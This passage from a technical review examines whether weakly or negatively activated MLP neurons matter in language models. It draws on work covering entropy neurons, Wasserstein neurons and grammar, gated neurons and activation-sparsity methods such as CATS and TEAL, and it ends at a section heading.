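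Other evidence suggests that small writes are unlikely to have large effects. All six models that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested were robust to small perturbations, which is known as an activation plateau. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the stream as divided into regions. Within a region, small changes barely affect the output, but at a boundary they can change it a lot. Randomly initialised models have no such regions, and the boundaries get sharper with training and model size.

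Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced this behaviour to the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token and gradually moved the residual stream at that token from its state in the first prompt to its state in the second. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, switched to near the second's over a short part of the path, and stayed there. Holding the MLP outputs constant along the path removed these plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The MLP layers were most sensitive at the boundary between the plateaus.

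A small output from a neuron in an early layer is therefore likely to have little effect when the input is well inside a region, but may have a large effect when the input is near a boundary. The same neuron could be necessary for one sentence and irrelevant to a similar one. But none of these experiments varied one neuron's activation on its own, so we can't tell from them how many neurons' output vectors lie along sensitive directions.

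### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons are a well-studied example of important neurons that one standard measure misses, because their direct effect on the logits is small. A small direct effect is not the same as a small activation. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons work, using six in the last layer of GPT-2 Small as its main example.

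These neurons have long output vectors, but they write in directions that the unembedding shrinks nearly to zero. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about a dozen directions in it are shrunk this much. Writing in those directions adds almost nothing directly to any logit, but it makes the stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

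Suppose the stream vector has length 10 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to it. The new length is √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, so normalisation multiplies the other contributions by 10/12.5 = 0.8. A logit difference of 4 between two tokens becomes 3.2. If those are the only two candidates, the leading token's probability falls from 98.2% to 96.1%. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. Entropy neurons get their name from this effect, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are.

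To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its mean, once letting the final LayerNorm's divisor change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the loss changed by about the same amount either way. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. Ablating any of the top three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning the model but keeping LayerNorm weakened the effect without eliminating it.

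The neuron with the strongest effect in GPT-2 Small does not seem to be weakly active. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 tokens repeated twice, so that it could predict the second copy with high confidence. When they kept this neuron's activation from rising above its mean on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron's activation rises when the text starts to repeat, and the paper plots it on axes that run to 8 or 10. A ranking by activation might well include this neuron, but a ranking by direct effect on the logits would probably leave it out.

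Small writes also have little effect through this mechanism. In the example above, a write of length 0.5 instead of 7.5 would lengthen the stream vector from 10 to 10.0125 and shrink the logits by about 0.1%. Even if the write pointed along the stream vector, the length would change by only 5%. An entropy neuron with a small activation would therefore need a long output vector to have much effect.

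Not all entropy neurons have long output vectors. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) selected entropy neurons in several models by where they write, without requiring a long output vector. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons had shorter output vectors than other neurons in the layer. The paper tested whether entropy neurons keep models from copying false statements in the prompt, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy."

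In Phi-1.5, ablating 12 of these neurons changed the source of the model's answers more than ablating almost any of 100 random groups of the same size, but the effect was small in absolute terms. Of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's own knowledge, 2.5% switched to the prompt's false statement, compared with 0.3% for the random groups.

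## Negative activations and grammar in models with smooth activation functions

GELU and SiLU turn a negative pre-activation into a small negative number, where ReLU would give zero. Kong and colleagues tested whether a model's computation depends on these small outputs by setting them to zero in about 1% of its neurons and changing nothing else. Two of the three models they altered then scored barely above chance on one grammar test.

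This is direct evidence that models depend on outputs that many interpretability researchers ignore. It is less clear whether this is evidence about weak activations, because a gated layer can enlarge a small negative output and Kong and colleagues didn't choose the neurons for weak activity.

### Wasserstein neurons

The experiments concern neurons whose pre-activations have an unusual distribution. Over ordinary text, many neurons' pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve, but some neurons' distributions have several peaks or a lopsided tail. To find these neurons, Kong and colleagues recorded every neuron's pre-activations while each model processed Wikipedia text. They standardized each neuron's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distribution and a standard normal distribution.

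The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the values must move to turn one distribution into the other. A neuron with an exactly normal distribution scores 0. A neuron whose rescaled pre-activations are −1 at half of all tokens and 1 at the other half scores about 0.54. Wasserstein neurons are the ones with the highest scores in their layer, usually the top 1%. In a gated layer, the score uses only the number that goes into SiLU, so the second number and the output vector don't affect which neurons are selected.

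Earlier work had found that these neurons give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. A second score, mapping difficulty, measures this by averaging a ratio over many random pairs of tokens. The numerator is the gap between the pair's two pre-activations, divided by the median gap. The denominator is the distance between the pair's two input vectors, divided by the largest such distance. If two inputs are 0.2 times as far apart as the most distant pair, and their pre-activations differ by three times the median gap, the pair's ratio is 3/0.2 = 15.

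Wasserstein distance and mapping difficulty pick out mostly the same neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons in the top 1% on both scores made up 67% to 83% of those in the top 1% on either, depending on the layer. The overlap between Wasserstein distance and simple lopsidedness was only 24% to 53%. Selecting neurons by mapping difficulty instead of Wasserstein distance gave qualitatively the same ablation results.

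In models with smooth activation functions, the unusual shape of a Wasserstein neuron's histogram lies mostly below zero. In one such neuron from Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, the negative side has several peaks. In one from OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, the main peak is below zero and the extra bumps are on the positive side. We would expect this if training shapes the range where differences between values can affect later layers, since ReLU maps all negative values to zero.

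### Switching off the negative half

Kong and colleagues replaced each selected neuron's pre-activation t with max(t, 0). GELU and SiLU both map zero to zero, so this ablates the neuron to zero at every token where its pre-activation is negative and changes nothing at the others. The same holds in a gated layer, where the activation is SiLU's output times a second number.

For a typical neuron, the intervention affects most tokens. Across all neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the gate's pre-activation is negative about 75% of the time, though the figure for Wasserstein neurons may differ. How much the intervention removes depends on how negative the pre-activation is. The table gives SiLU's output and the amount a gated neuron loses if its second number is 4.

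| Gate pre-activation | SiLU output | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 7.05 | 7.05 |
| −0.5 | −0.189 | −0.76 | 0 |
| −1.28 | −0.278 | −1.11 | 0 |
| −3 | −0.142 | −0.57 | 0 |
| −6 | −0.015 | −0.06 | 0 |

For a given second number, most of the change comes from mildly negative pre-activations, because a neuron with a pre-activation of −6 was already almost off.

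Clamping 2% of the neurons in each layer in this way doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In Qwen3 8B, doubling perplexity required clamping 5%. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised perplexity far less.

Kong and colleagues also clamped the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, whose pre-activations are closest to a bell curve. They had to clamp roughly the lowest 20% of all neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral to raise perplexity as much as clamping the top 1% did. Llama has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, so they had to clamp about 160,000 of the lowest neurons to match the effect of clamping the top 4,600 or so.

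### Grammar and other abilities

A model with higher perplexity is worse at predicting text in general, so its grammar might suffer for that reason alone. To check this, Kong and colleagues clamped enough low-scoring neurons to match the perplexity of the model with clamped Wasserstein neurons, then gave both models the same tests. If grammar suffered only because prediction got worse overall, both should do about equally badly.

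Two of the tests measure grammar. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and TSE (Targeted Syntactic Evaluation) has about 350,000 pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP covers 13 areas of grammar, while TSE covers three: agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context.

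Eight other benchmarks cover science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with those eight averaged.

| Model | Test | Top 1% Wasserstein neurons clamped | Perplexity-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | −3.7 | +0.3 |
| | TSE | −29.2 | +1.5 |
| | Other benchmarks | −3.9 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | −5.4 | −0.5 |
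| | TSE | −30.0 | +2.6 |
| | Other benchmarks | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| | TSE | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| | Other benchmarks | −2.0 | −1.7 |

Clamping 1% of neurons at random changed neither grammar score by more than 0.3 points in any model.

The contrast is strong in Llama and Mistral, where clamping the Wasserstein neurons cut TSE accuracy from about 84% to 55%, while clamping 40% to 50% of the low-scoring control neurons slightly raised it. On the other benchmarks, clamping the low-scoring neurons did more harm. In Llama, it raised error by about 11 points, compared with about 4 for the Wasserstein neurons, and truthfulness was the only one of the eight benchmarks to show the opposite pattern. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a neuroscience term for cases where two kinds of damage each impair an ability that the other leaves intact.

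Most of the effect is on TSE, which is built around three constructions. The loss on BLiMP, a broader test of grammar, is much milder. In Llama, it is no larger than the average loss on the benchmarks that don't test grammar, and it stands out only because the control didn't change the BLiMP score.

Qwen doesn't show the double dissociation. Clamping the Wasserstein neurons did slightly more damage than the control on the other benchmarks as well as on grammar. Kong and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that clamping still harmed grammar more than the other abilities. The figures support that for TSE, but the losses on BLiMP and the other benchmarks are about equal.

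Compared with the perplexity-matched control, clamping the Wasserstein neurons in Llama made the model worse at predicting determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Because this analysis uses ordinary text rather than constructed sentence pairs, it provides some independent support for the link to grammar.

### Early layers and early training

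To find where the damage arises, Kong and colleagues split Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and clamped the Wasserstein neurons in one group at a time. Clamping the early layers did the most damage. Clamping the first four raised error by 20% on TSE's sentences with words like "ever". On BLiMP, the early layers mattered most for subject–verb agreement and for ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader can fill in). Errors accumulated as they clamped more groups, starting from the first.

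Writes of a given length tend to have larger effects in early layers anyway, so the experiment can't show whether early layers also contribute more to processing grammar.

Kong and colleagues followed the same neurons over time using copies of the Pythia models saved at many points in training. The neurons that end up with the highest Wasserstein distances become distinct within the first 25,000 steps (about 50 billion tokens). Their weights change faster than average early on and then settle.

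Kong and colleagues clamped the same 5% of neurons in each saved copy of Pythia 1.4B. Clamping caused more errors on BLiMP and TSE in copies where the neurons' distributions had become more unusual. Neither random neurons nor the perplexity-matched control showed this trend. This makes it less likely that disturbing the neurons' weights was harmful from the start, and suggests that the model's dependence on these neurons grew as their distributions became more unusual.

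### How neuron 5176 separates similar inputs

Neuron 5176, in the second MLP layer of Pythia 1.4B, illustrates a possible use for a neuron's negative range. Kong and colleagues grouped 2,000 random tokens from Wikipedia text into 1,000 pairs and picked the ten pairs that the neuron separated most relative to how similar the inputs were. Most of the words in these pairs were grammatical, such as the preposition "for" paired with the determiner "the".

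In eight of the ten pairs, the neuron's pre-activations were negative for both words, but to different degrees. For illustration, suppose the pre-activation is −0.5 for one word and −3 for the other. GELU turns these into −0.154 and −0.004, so the neuron subtracts a little of its output vector from the residual stream for the first word and almost nothing for the second. Clamping sets both activations to zero and removes the difference.

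ReLU would also give zero for both words, so a ReLU neuron with the same weights couldn't separate them.

GELU never goes below −0.17, so two negative pre-activations produce activations at most 0.17 apart, while a positive and a negative one can produce activations several units apart. A difference of at most 0.17 matters only if the neuron's output vector is long, if the rest of the model is sensitive to that vector's direction, or if many similar neurons add to the effect.

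Mapping difficulty can also overstate what a neuron passes on, because it uses values from before the activation function. GELU gives nearly the same output for some inputs that are far apart, such as −0.1 and −2. Kong and colleagues report that an appreciable difference remains after GELU in neuron 5176. They ablated groups of neurons but not this neuron alone, so the example shows how the mechanism could work, but not that the model needs this neuron.

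Other neurons in the same layer have similarly readable patterns. One separates "and" from other words, another picks out numerals, and a third separates prepositions from determiners.

Kong and colleagues also counted how often both values in the most strongly separated pairs were negative. In Pythia 1.4B, at least 30% of the pairs in every layer except one had two negative values, and pairs with two positive values were comparatively rare. In Llama, most pairs had one positive and one negative value, though early layers had more negative pairs than later ones. Clamping also damaged grammar more in the Llama layers with more negative pairs.

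Kong and colleagues point out a mechanical explanation for that last correlation. Clamping makes the two values in a negative pair the same but keeps a positive and a negative value different. A layer with many negative pairs therefore loses more distinctions, whether or not those distinctions are especially important for grammar. They treat the correlation as only suggestive.

### Changing other parts of the activation function

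Clamping is one of four changes that Kong and colleagues made to SiLU in the Wasserstein neurons. The other three help narrow down what the result means.

Replacing SiLU with a straight line for positive inputs, as in ReLU, hardly changed the model's performance. The exact curve on the positive side therefore doesn't matter much, and small distortions of the activation function aren't harmful in themselves.

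Setting the positive values to zero did more damage than setting the negative values to zero, and it did more damage in Wasserstein neurons than in randomly chosen ones. The model therefore depends on both the negative and positive ranges of Wasserstein neurons, but more on the positive range.

The most dramatic change flipped the sign of the negative outputs, so that SiLU's −0.2 became +0.2. Doing this to 2% of the neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, more than setting the positive values to zero in the same share of neurons did. Because flipping keeps the size of each output, Kong and colleagues argue that the sign itself carries essential information. Keeping the size the same also makes it harder to attribute the damage to a change in the length of the residual stream and hence in normalisation.

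Flipping an output's sign moves it twice as far as setting it to zero does, so we should expect some of the additional damage. Flipping raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, which is an increase of about 5.9 in loss. Setting the negative values to zero in 2% of neurons at most roughly doubled perplexity in any of the three models, which is an increase of about 0.7 in loss. Flipping therefore raised loss more than eight times as much. It would have raised loss twice as much if the effect were proportional to distance, and four times as much if the effect grew with the square of distance.

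The flip is good evidence that later layers are sensitive to these outputs. It is weaker evidence that the model needs them, because it gives later layers a misleading signal instead of removing one. The smaller effect from setting the values to zero is the relevant result for whether the model needs them.

### Negative gate values in a single neuron

A gated neuron's activation is the product of its gate value and a second number, so it can be negative when the gate value is positive. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output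 vector. Clamping negative gate pre-activations would leave this behaviour intact because the gate is open when it occurs.

When the gate value and the second number are both negative, the activation is positive. Gerstner and Schütze found an interpretable example of this in OLMo-7B, neuron 31.9634 (neuron 9634 in the last layer). Its output vector points towards the token "again". Its two rows of input weights point roughly the opposite way, so the gate's pre-activation and the second number tend to be positive when the stream points away from "again".

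Three made-up cases show how the neuron behaves:

| What the stream contains | Gate pre-activation | Second number | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of "again" | 2 | 2 | 3.52 | Adds "again", cancelling its opposite |
| Some "again" | −1 | −4 | 1.08 | Adds more "again" |
| A lot of "again" | −6 | −8 | 0.12 | Almost none |

In the first case, the neuron counteracts what it detects. In the second, a mildly negative gate value reverses this effect, so the neuron reinforces a prediction already present. In the third, a strongly negative pre-activation closes the gate, and the reinforcement fades. The second case wouldn't exist with ReLU in place of SiLU.

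*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives figures for this neuron, 31.9634. It presents a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of the gate value and the second number, and shows the strongest examples of each of the four combinations. The researchers ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data. Both numbers were negative for neuron 31.9634 in about 17% of cases, and the strongest of these activations occurred where "again" was a plausible next token, such as after "once".

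These activations reached at most 1.58, while the neuron's activations overall ranged from −5.12 to 3.48. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a tool that lists only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed them. When both numbers were positive, the two strongest examples were on "door" and the end of "volcanoes", with no obvious pattern. When only the second number was negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

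An activation of 1.58 isn't small in absolute terms. SiLU's output is never below −0.28, so the gate value was small and the second number must have been at least 5.7 in size.

Gerstner and Schütze studied only one neuron, which they chose because it was likely to be interpretable, and they did not ablate it. They note that "again" already ranked high among the predictions before the neuron acted. The neuron makes "again" more likely, but removing it might rarely change the top prediction.

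### Weakening neurons

Neuron 31.9634 is one of what Gerstner and Schütze first called depletion neurons, whose output vectors point against a direction they detect. In 2026, Gerstner and colleagues sorted the neurons of gated models into strengthening and weakening ones. According to Oh and colleagues, they did this by computing the cosine similarity between each neuron's input weights and its output vector, and comparing it with the values for mismatched pairs.

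The sign of the gate value can reverse this label. Write s for the gate value, u for the neuron's row of W_up and w for its output vector, so that the neuron writes s(u·x)w. The part of this write that lies along u has the sign of

s × (u·x) × (u·w)

If u·w is negative and s is positive, the neuron writes against the u already in the stream and so weakens it. If s is negative, the same neuron strengthens it. Oh and colleagues note that a neuron whose gate is usually closed has a negative average gate value, so its behavior on real text can differ from what one would infer from its weights alone.

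Weakening neurons don't seem to be inactive as a class. Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation, across neurons, between this cosine and how often the gate value is positive. Weakening neurons therefore tend to look more active than average when activity is measured by counting positive gate values, so this class is not an obvious place to look for neurons that are both weakly active and necessary.

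### How low these activations are

In the three gated models, the activations may not have been low, because the second number can enlarge a small gate value, as it does in neuron 31.9634. Kong and colleagues used only the gate's pre-activation to select neurons and to intervene, and they don't report how large the removed activations or writes were.

Pythia 1.4B is a cleaner case because it has plain GELU layers. Clamping removed only activations smaller than 0.17 in size, yet this caused grammatical errors. At 5% of the 8,192 neurons per layer, the group had about 410 neurons in each of 24 layers, so many small activations can matter together. What these neurons add to the layer's output need not be equally small, since it also depends on the lengths of their output vectors.

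A neuron with a strongly negative pre-activation can count as strongly driven or as off, depending on whether we measure its pre-activation or its activation. A pre-activation of −6 is as clear a response to the input as a pre-activation of 6, but the resulting activation is close to zero, and only the activation reaches the rest of the model.

The way the neurons were selected also limits the conclusion, because rescaling every distribution to the same mean and standard deviation discards the size of the pre-activations. A neuron with a high Wasserstein distance can therefore have large or small typical values. Removing these neurons' positive values did even more damage, so many of them may activate strongly on some inputs and could rank near the top by activation.

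Two alternative explanations would need further experiments. The first is that clamping Wasserstein neurons may remove larger vectors from the residual stream. The random control matched the number of neurons and the other control matched perplexity, but neither matched the length of the removed vectors. If Wasserstein neurons have longer output vectors or larger second numbers than the low-scoring ones, that could partly explain why 1% of neurons mattered as much as 20% to 50%.

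The other possibility is that clamping removes a constant that later layers depend on. If a GELU neuron's output is near −0.15 at most tokens, it subtracts nearly the same vector each time, and setting the output to zero removes that vector. Replacing each negative output with the neuron's average negative output would keep the constant and remove only the differences between tokens. The pattern of errors is some evidence against this explanation, since there is no obvious reason why removing a constant would hurt determiners more than nouns. The explanation is also less plausible in gated layers, where the second number can change sign from token to token.

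Someone who interprets neurons by their strongest activations is more likely to misdescribe such neurons than to overlook them. A description based on the passages that activate a neuron most strongly could be accurate about its positive range but omit a grammatical role that depends on its negative range.

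## What happens when weakly active neurons are switched off

Kong and colleagues chose their neurons by the shape of a distribution, not by how weakly they activate. Sparse activation, a method for speeding up language models, selects by weakness directly, setting the smallest values in a layer to zero at every token. In effect, this tests whether weakly active neurons matter by switching off many at once.

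Researchers switch off weakly active neurons to make models faster. When a model writes text one token at a time, most of the delay comes from moving weights from memory to the processor. If a neuron's activation is zero, its output vector contributes nothing, so the computer doesn't need to fetch it. Researchers therefore look for the largest share of neurons they can zero without making the model's answers worse.

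The selection is made separately for each token, so a neuron that is usually off keeps its occasional strong activations. Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters in one layer of Llama-2-7B. When four texts at once shared a single choice of neurons, zeroing 38% of activations caused as much error as zeroing 60% for one text alone.

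Sparse activation always sets the neurons it switches off to zero, so it can't test neurons that convey information by being inactive. If the model gets worse, the likely cause is that the neurons' small outputs have large effects on later computation, or that many of these outputs add up.

### Exact zeros in older models

In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the neurons with the smallest outputs in three models and tested the models on PIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday physical reasoning. OPT-6.7B lost less than 5% accuracy with over 60% of its neurons off, but Llama-3-8B and Phi-2 lost a lot of accuracy with under 20% off.

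Song and colleagues begin their explanation with the activation function. In OPT, which uses ReLU, many neurons output exactly zero at any given token. Almost no neurons do so in Llama-3, which uses SiLU, or Phi-2, which uses GELU. In the slides for their talk, they conclude that switching neurons off based on the magnitude of their activations does not work for modern models.

OPT's robustness is thus poor evidence that weak activations are unimportant, since most of the neurons switched off in it were probably already at zero. Liu and colleagues put the natural share of zeros in ReLU transformers at around 95%. That share depends on the activation function rather than the model's age. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of activations are exactly zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a newer model that squares the output of ReLU.

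The lack of exact zeros explains why switching neurons off affects Llama-3 and Phi-2, but not why the effect is so large, since the smallest activations are close to zero anyway. Song and colleagues add that newer models have less redundancy. They also argue that neurons with small outputs are still correlated with the model's gradients, so removing them disrupts the consistency between successive generated tokens.

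Their other tests gave mixed results. With 10% switched off, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77% to 57% on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With 30% switched off, it fell to 39%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Switching off 10% barely changed Phi-2's scores for writing headlines and rephrasing questions, or the question-answering scores of two small models, Gemma-2B and MobiLlama-0.5B.

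### Evidence that zeroing small values costs little

Two papers from 2024 report nearly the opposite. In *CATS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) zeroed small gate values, the outputs of SiLU in a gated layer. They gave each layer a fixed cutoff, set at the magnitude below which a chosen share of its gate values fell when the model ran on 500 text samples. Liu and colleagues' method, TEAL, applies cutoffs to the inputs of every weight matrix, which include the full activations of MLP neurons as well as entries of the residual stream and values inside the attention layers.

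The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks for CATS and six for TEAL, with no retraining in either case.

| Method and model | Share zeroed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATS, Mistral-7B | 50% | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| | 70% | 69.9 | 67.1 |
| | 90% | 69.9 | 43.7 |
| CATS, Llama-2-7B | 50% | 65.9 | 64.3 |
| | 70% | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| TEAL, Llama-3-8B | 40% | 68.1 | 66.2 |
| | 50% | 68.1 | 63.4 |
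| | 65% | 68.1 | 52.6 |
| TEAL, Llama-3-70B | 50% | 80.4 | 78.3 |

A small loss at 50% and a collapse at 90% is what one would expect from the distribution of activations. Liu and colleagues found that activations inside MLP layers roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. Suppose that they follow it exactly, that all output vectors are equally long, and that the writes point in unrelated directions. The squared length of a sum of writes is then about the sum of their squared lengths. If we remove the weakest share p of the neurons, the removed part makes up this fraction of the total squared length:

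1 − (1 − p)(1 + t + t²/2), where t = −ln(1 − p)

| Share of neurons removed | Share of squared length removed | Length of the error relative to the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% | 18% |
| 70% | 12% | 35% |
| 90% | 40% | 64% |

On these assumptions, removing the weakest 20% of neurons changes the layer's output by only 4% of its length. Removing them would cause a large loss of accuracy only if their outputs lined up with each other or with directions to which later layers are unusually sensitive. Song and colleagues' result would be remarkable evidence for this if it came from MLP neurons alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small activation could have a large effect if it multiplies large weights, but they found that ignoring this possibility worked well in practice.

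Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested more models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. At each token, they kept the largest values that together made up a chosen fraction of the sum of absolute values, and zeroed the rest. They measured each model's critical sparsity, the highest share of zeros at which it kept at least 99% of its original accuracy. Critical sparsity tended to rise with model size, and larger models could also do without a larger fraction of the total magnitude. Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little.

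### Small values and negative values

Lee and colleagues also replaced SiLU with ReLU throughout Mistral-7B, which sets every negative gate value to zero. Average accuracy fell from 69.9 to 32.3. It was 43.7 when they zeroed the smallest 90% of gate values, which they describe as comparable to the share ReLU zeroes.

This helps reconcile CATS with the damage to grammar that Kong and colleagues found. The CATS cutoff for 70% sparsity is about 0.15, while SiLU's negative outputs go down to −0.28. CATS therefore keeps the gate values from pre-activations between roughly −2.9 and −0.4, and clamping removes them. Many of the values that clamping removes are among the larger gate values in their layer, in magnitude. The comparison isn't exact, because ReLU also changes the positive values slightly.

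### Why the results disagree

Lee and colleagues also used PIQA, so differences between tasks can't explain the conflicting results on it. Mistral-7B scored 80.7% on PIQA unaltered, 80.1% with half of its gate values set to zero and 80.0% with 70% set to zero. The choice of model can't explain much either. Llama-3-8B, which did badly in Song and colleagues' tests, lost less than five points on average across six tasks, including PIQA, when Liu and colleagues set half of all inputs to zero.

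The gap between CATS and TEAL comes from a difference in what the researchers zeroed. CATS removes neurons with small gate values, but a gate value can be small when the full activation is not. If the gate value is −0.1 and the second number is 8, the activation is −0.8, and CATS would remove the neuron at a cutoff of 0.15. It would keep a neuron with a gate value of 0.5 and a second number of 0.1, whose activation is only 0.05. Liu and colleagues identify this as a weakness of CATS, and Szatkowski and colleagues found that models tolerate more zeros among full activations than among gate values. Like CATS, the method of Song and colleagues ranks MLP neurons by the output of the activation function, which in Llama-3 is the gate value.

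The methods differ more in how they treat attention. Song and colleagues switch off whole attention heads in the same proportion as neurons. Phi-2 has 32 heads per layer, so switching off 10% removes about three from every layer. Szatkowski and colleagues don't change attention, and neither does CATS. TEAL zeroes individual numbers rather than whole heads.

The first tokens of a text may also matter. Attention heads often weight them heavily regardless of their content, and Liu and colleagues found that zeroing small values at those tokens did far more damage than at later ones. They therefore zeroed no values in the first half of each text when measuring perplexity or running tasks scored by the probability of an answer. Song and colleagues don't mention exempting early tokens when they describe their method.

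Song and colleagues also switched off neurons only in Phi-2's MLP layers. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly, and scored its free-text answers by BLEU, which measures how much their wording overlaps with reference answers.

| Share switched off in Phi-2 | BLEU, MLP neurons only | BLEU, attention heads only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.9 | 33.9 |
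| 20% | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 23.2 | 20.5 |
| 60% | 24.2 | 16.2 |
| 80% | 13.1 | 13.0 |

Switching off the weakest 20% of MLP neurons lowers the score by almost ten points, but switching off the next 40%, which have larger outputs, lowers it no further. Llama-3-8B behaves in a similarly odd way when neurons and heads are switched off together, scoring 15.0 with 10% off and 18.7 with 30% off. If the damage came from losing many small contributions, it should grow as more of them are removed. Perhaps BLEU falls early and then levels off because changing a few tokens is enough to move a free-text answer away from the reference wording. This can't explain the result on MNLI, where each question has a single right answer.

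Switching off weakly active neurons could harm long answers more than multiple-choice answers, because every altered token becomes part of the input for the next. The evidence is mixed. Szatkowski and colleagues found that a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B improved slightly on TruthfulQA when a moderate share of its activations were set to zero. They also tested LLaDA-8B, which fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its critical sparsity for full activations was 81% on a coding test and 83% on PIQA, but only 51% on WinoGrande, a multiple-choice test of what pronouns refer to.

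The removal of whole heads and the treatment of the first tokens are the most plausible causes of the conflict over PIQA, but this is an inference. A direct test would be to run Llama-3-8B on PIQA with only its weakest MLP neurons switched off, once with the first tokens exempt and once with them included. For now, the results of CATS, TEAL and Szatkowski and colleagues agree across several model families, and they outweigh the Llama-3-8B result as evidence about MLP neurons. The question is more open for Phi-2, which has plain GELU layers, because none of those three groups reports results for such a model.

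### Ablating one neuron across its whole range

Sparse activation compares neurons with each other at one token. We can also follow a single neuron over many inputs and measure how much of its effect occurs when it is strongly active. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) did this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Its neurons are channels, each of which detects a pattern anywhere in the image.

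Researchers set one channel at a time to zero and recorded the change in accuracy and loss for every image in a standard test set. They combined the two changes into one impact score per image and ignored its sign. They then sorted the images by the channel's average activation and added up the scores, starting with the image where activation was highest.

| Images with the strongest activations | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block |
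|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 55% | 85% |

An image in the top 0.2% of a channel's activations has almost eight times the average impact, so strong activations matter more. But they are rare, and the weaker half of a channel's activations still accounts for 23% of its impact overall and 45% in the first layer.

Weaker activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. One channel in the last block responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods that describe a channel using only the images that activate it most did not identify its response to dog-like animals.

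These figures may not carry over to language models. Oikarinen and Weng ran this ablation only on ResNet-50, though they also scored their neuron descriptions on vision transformers. Averaging over the image also means a channel can count as weakly active even if it responds strongly to one small patch.

### Weak together or weak alone

Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so switching off 10% ablates some 46,000 at every token. Suppose this lowers the logit of the right answer by 3. Each neuron might contribute about 0.00007, in which case no single neuron is necessary, or one neuron might contribute nearly everything. Ablating them all together gives the same result either way, so even the large losses that Song and colleagues report don't establish that any individual weakly active neuron is necessary.

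One could tell the cases apart by splitting the 46,000 neurons into two random halves and switching off each in turn. If the effect is spread evenly, the logit should fall by about 1.5 whichever half is off. If one neuron is responsible, the logit should fall by about 3 when the half containing it is off and barely change when the other half is. Repeating this on the half that contains the neuron would isolate it in about 16 steps. The effects may not add up this neatly in practice, especially if some neurons can compensate for others.

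If the output often depended on a single weakly active neuron, switching it off along with thousands of others would usually cause a noticeable loss. The small losses in CATS and TEAL therefore suggest that such neurons are uncommon on the inputs tested, but average accuracy could hide a fair number of them. For example, Mistral-7B's net loss of one point at 50% sparsity could reflect 5% of answers changing from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, and some of those changes could result from switching off a single neuron.

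Oikarinen and Weng ablated channels one at a time, so their result applies to individual channels. But they report shares of each channel's own total impact. If that total is tiny, 23% of it is even smaller, and there may be no single image that depends much on the channel.

### Computation or tolerated noise

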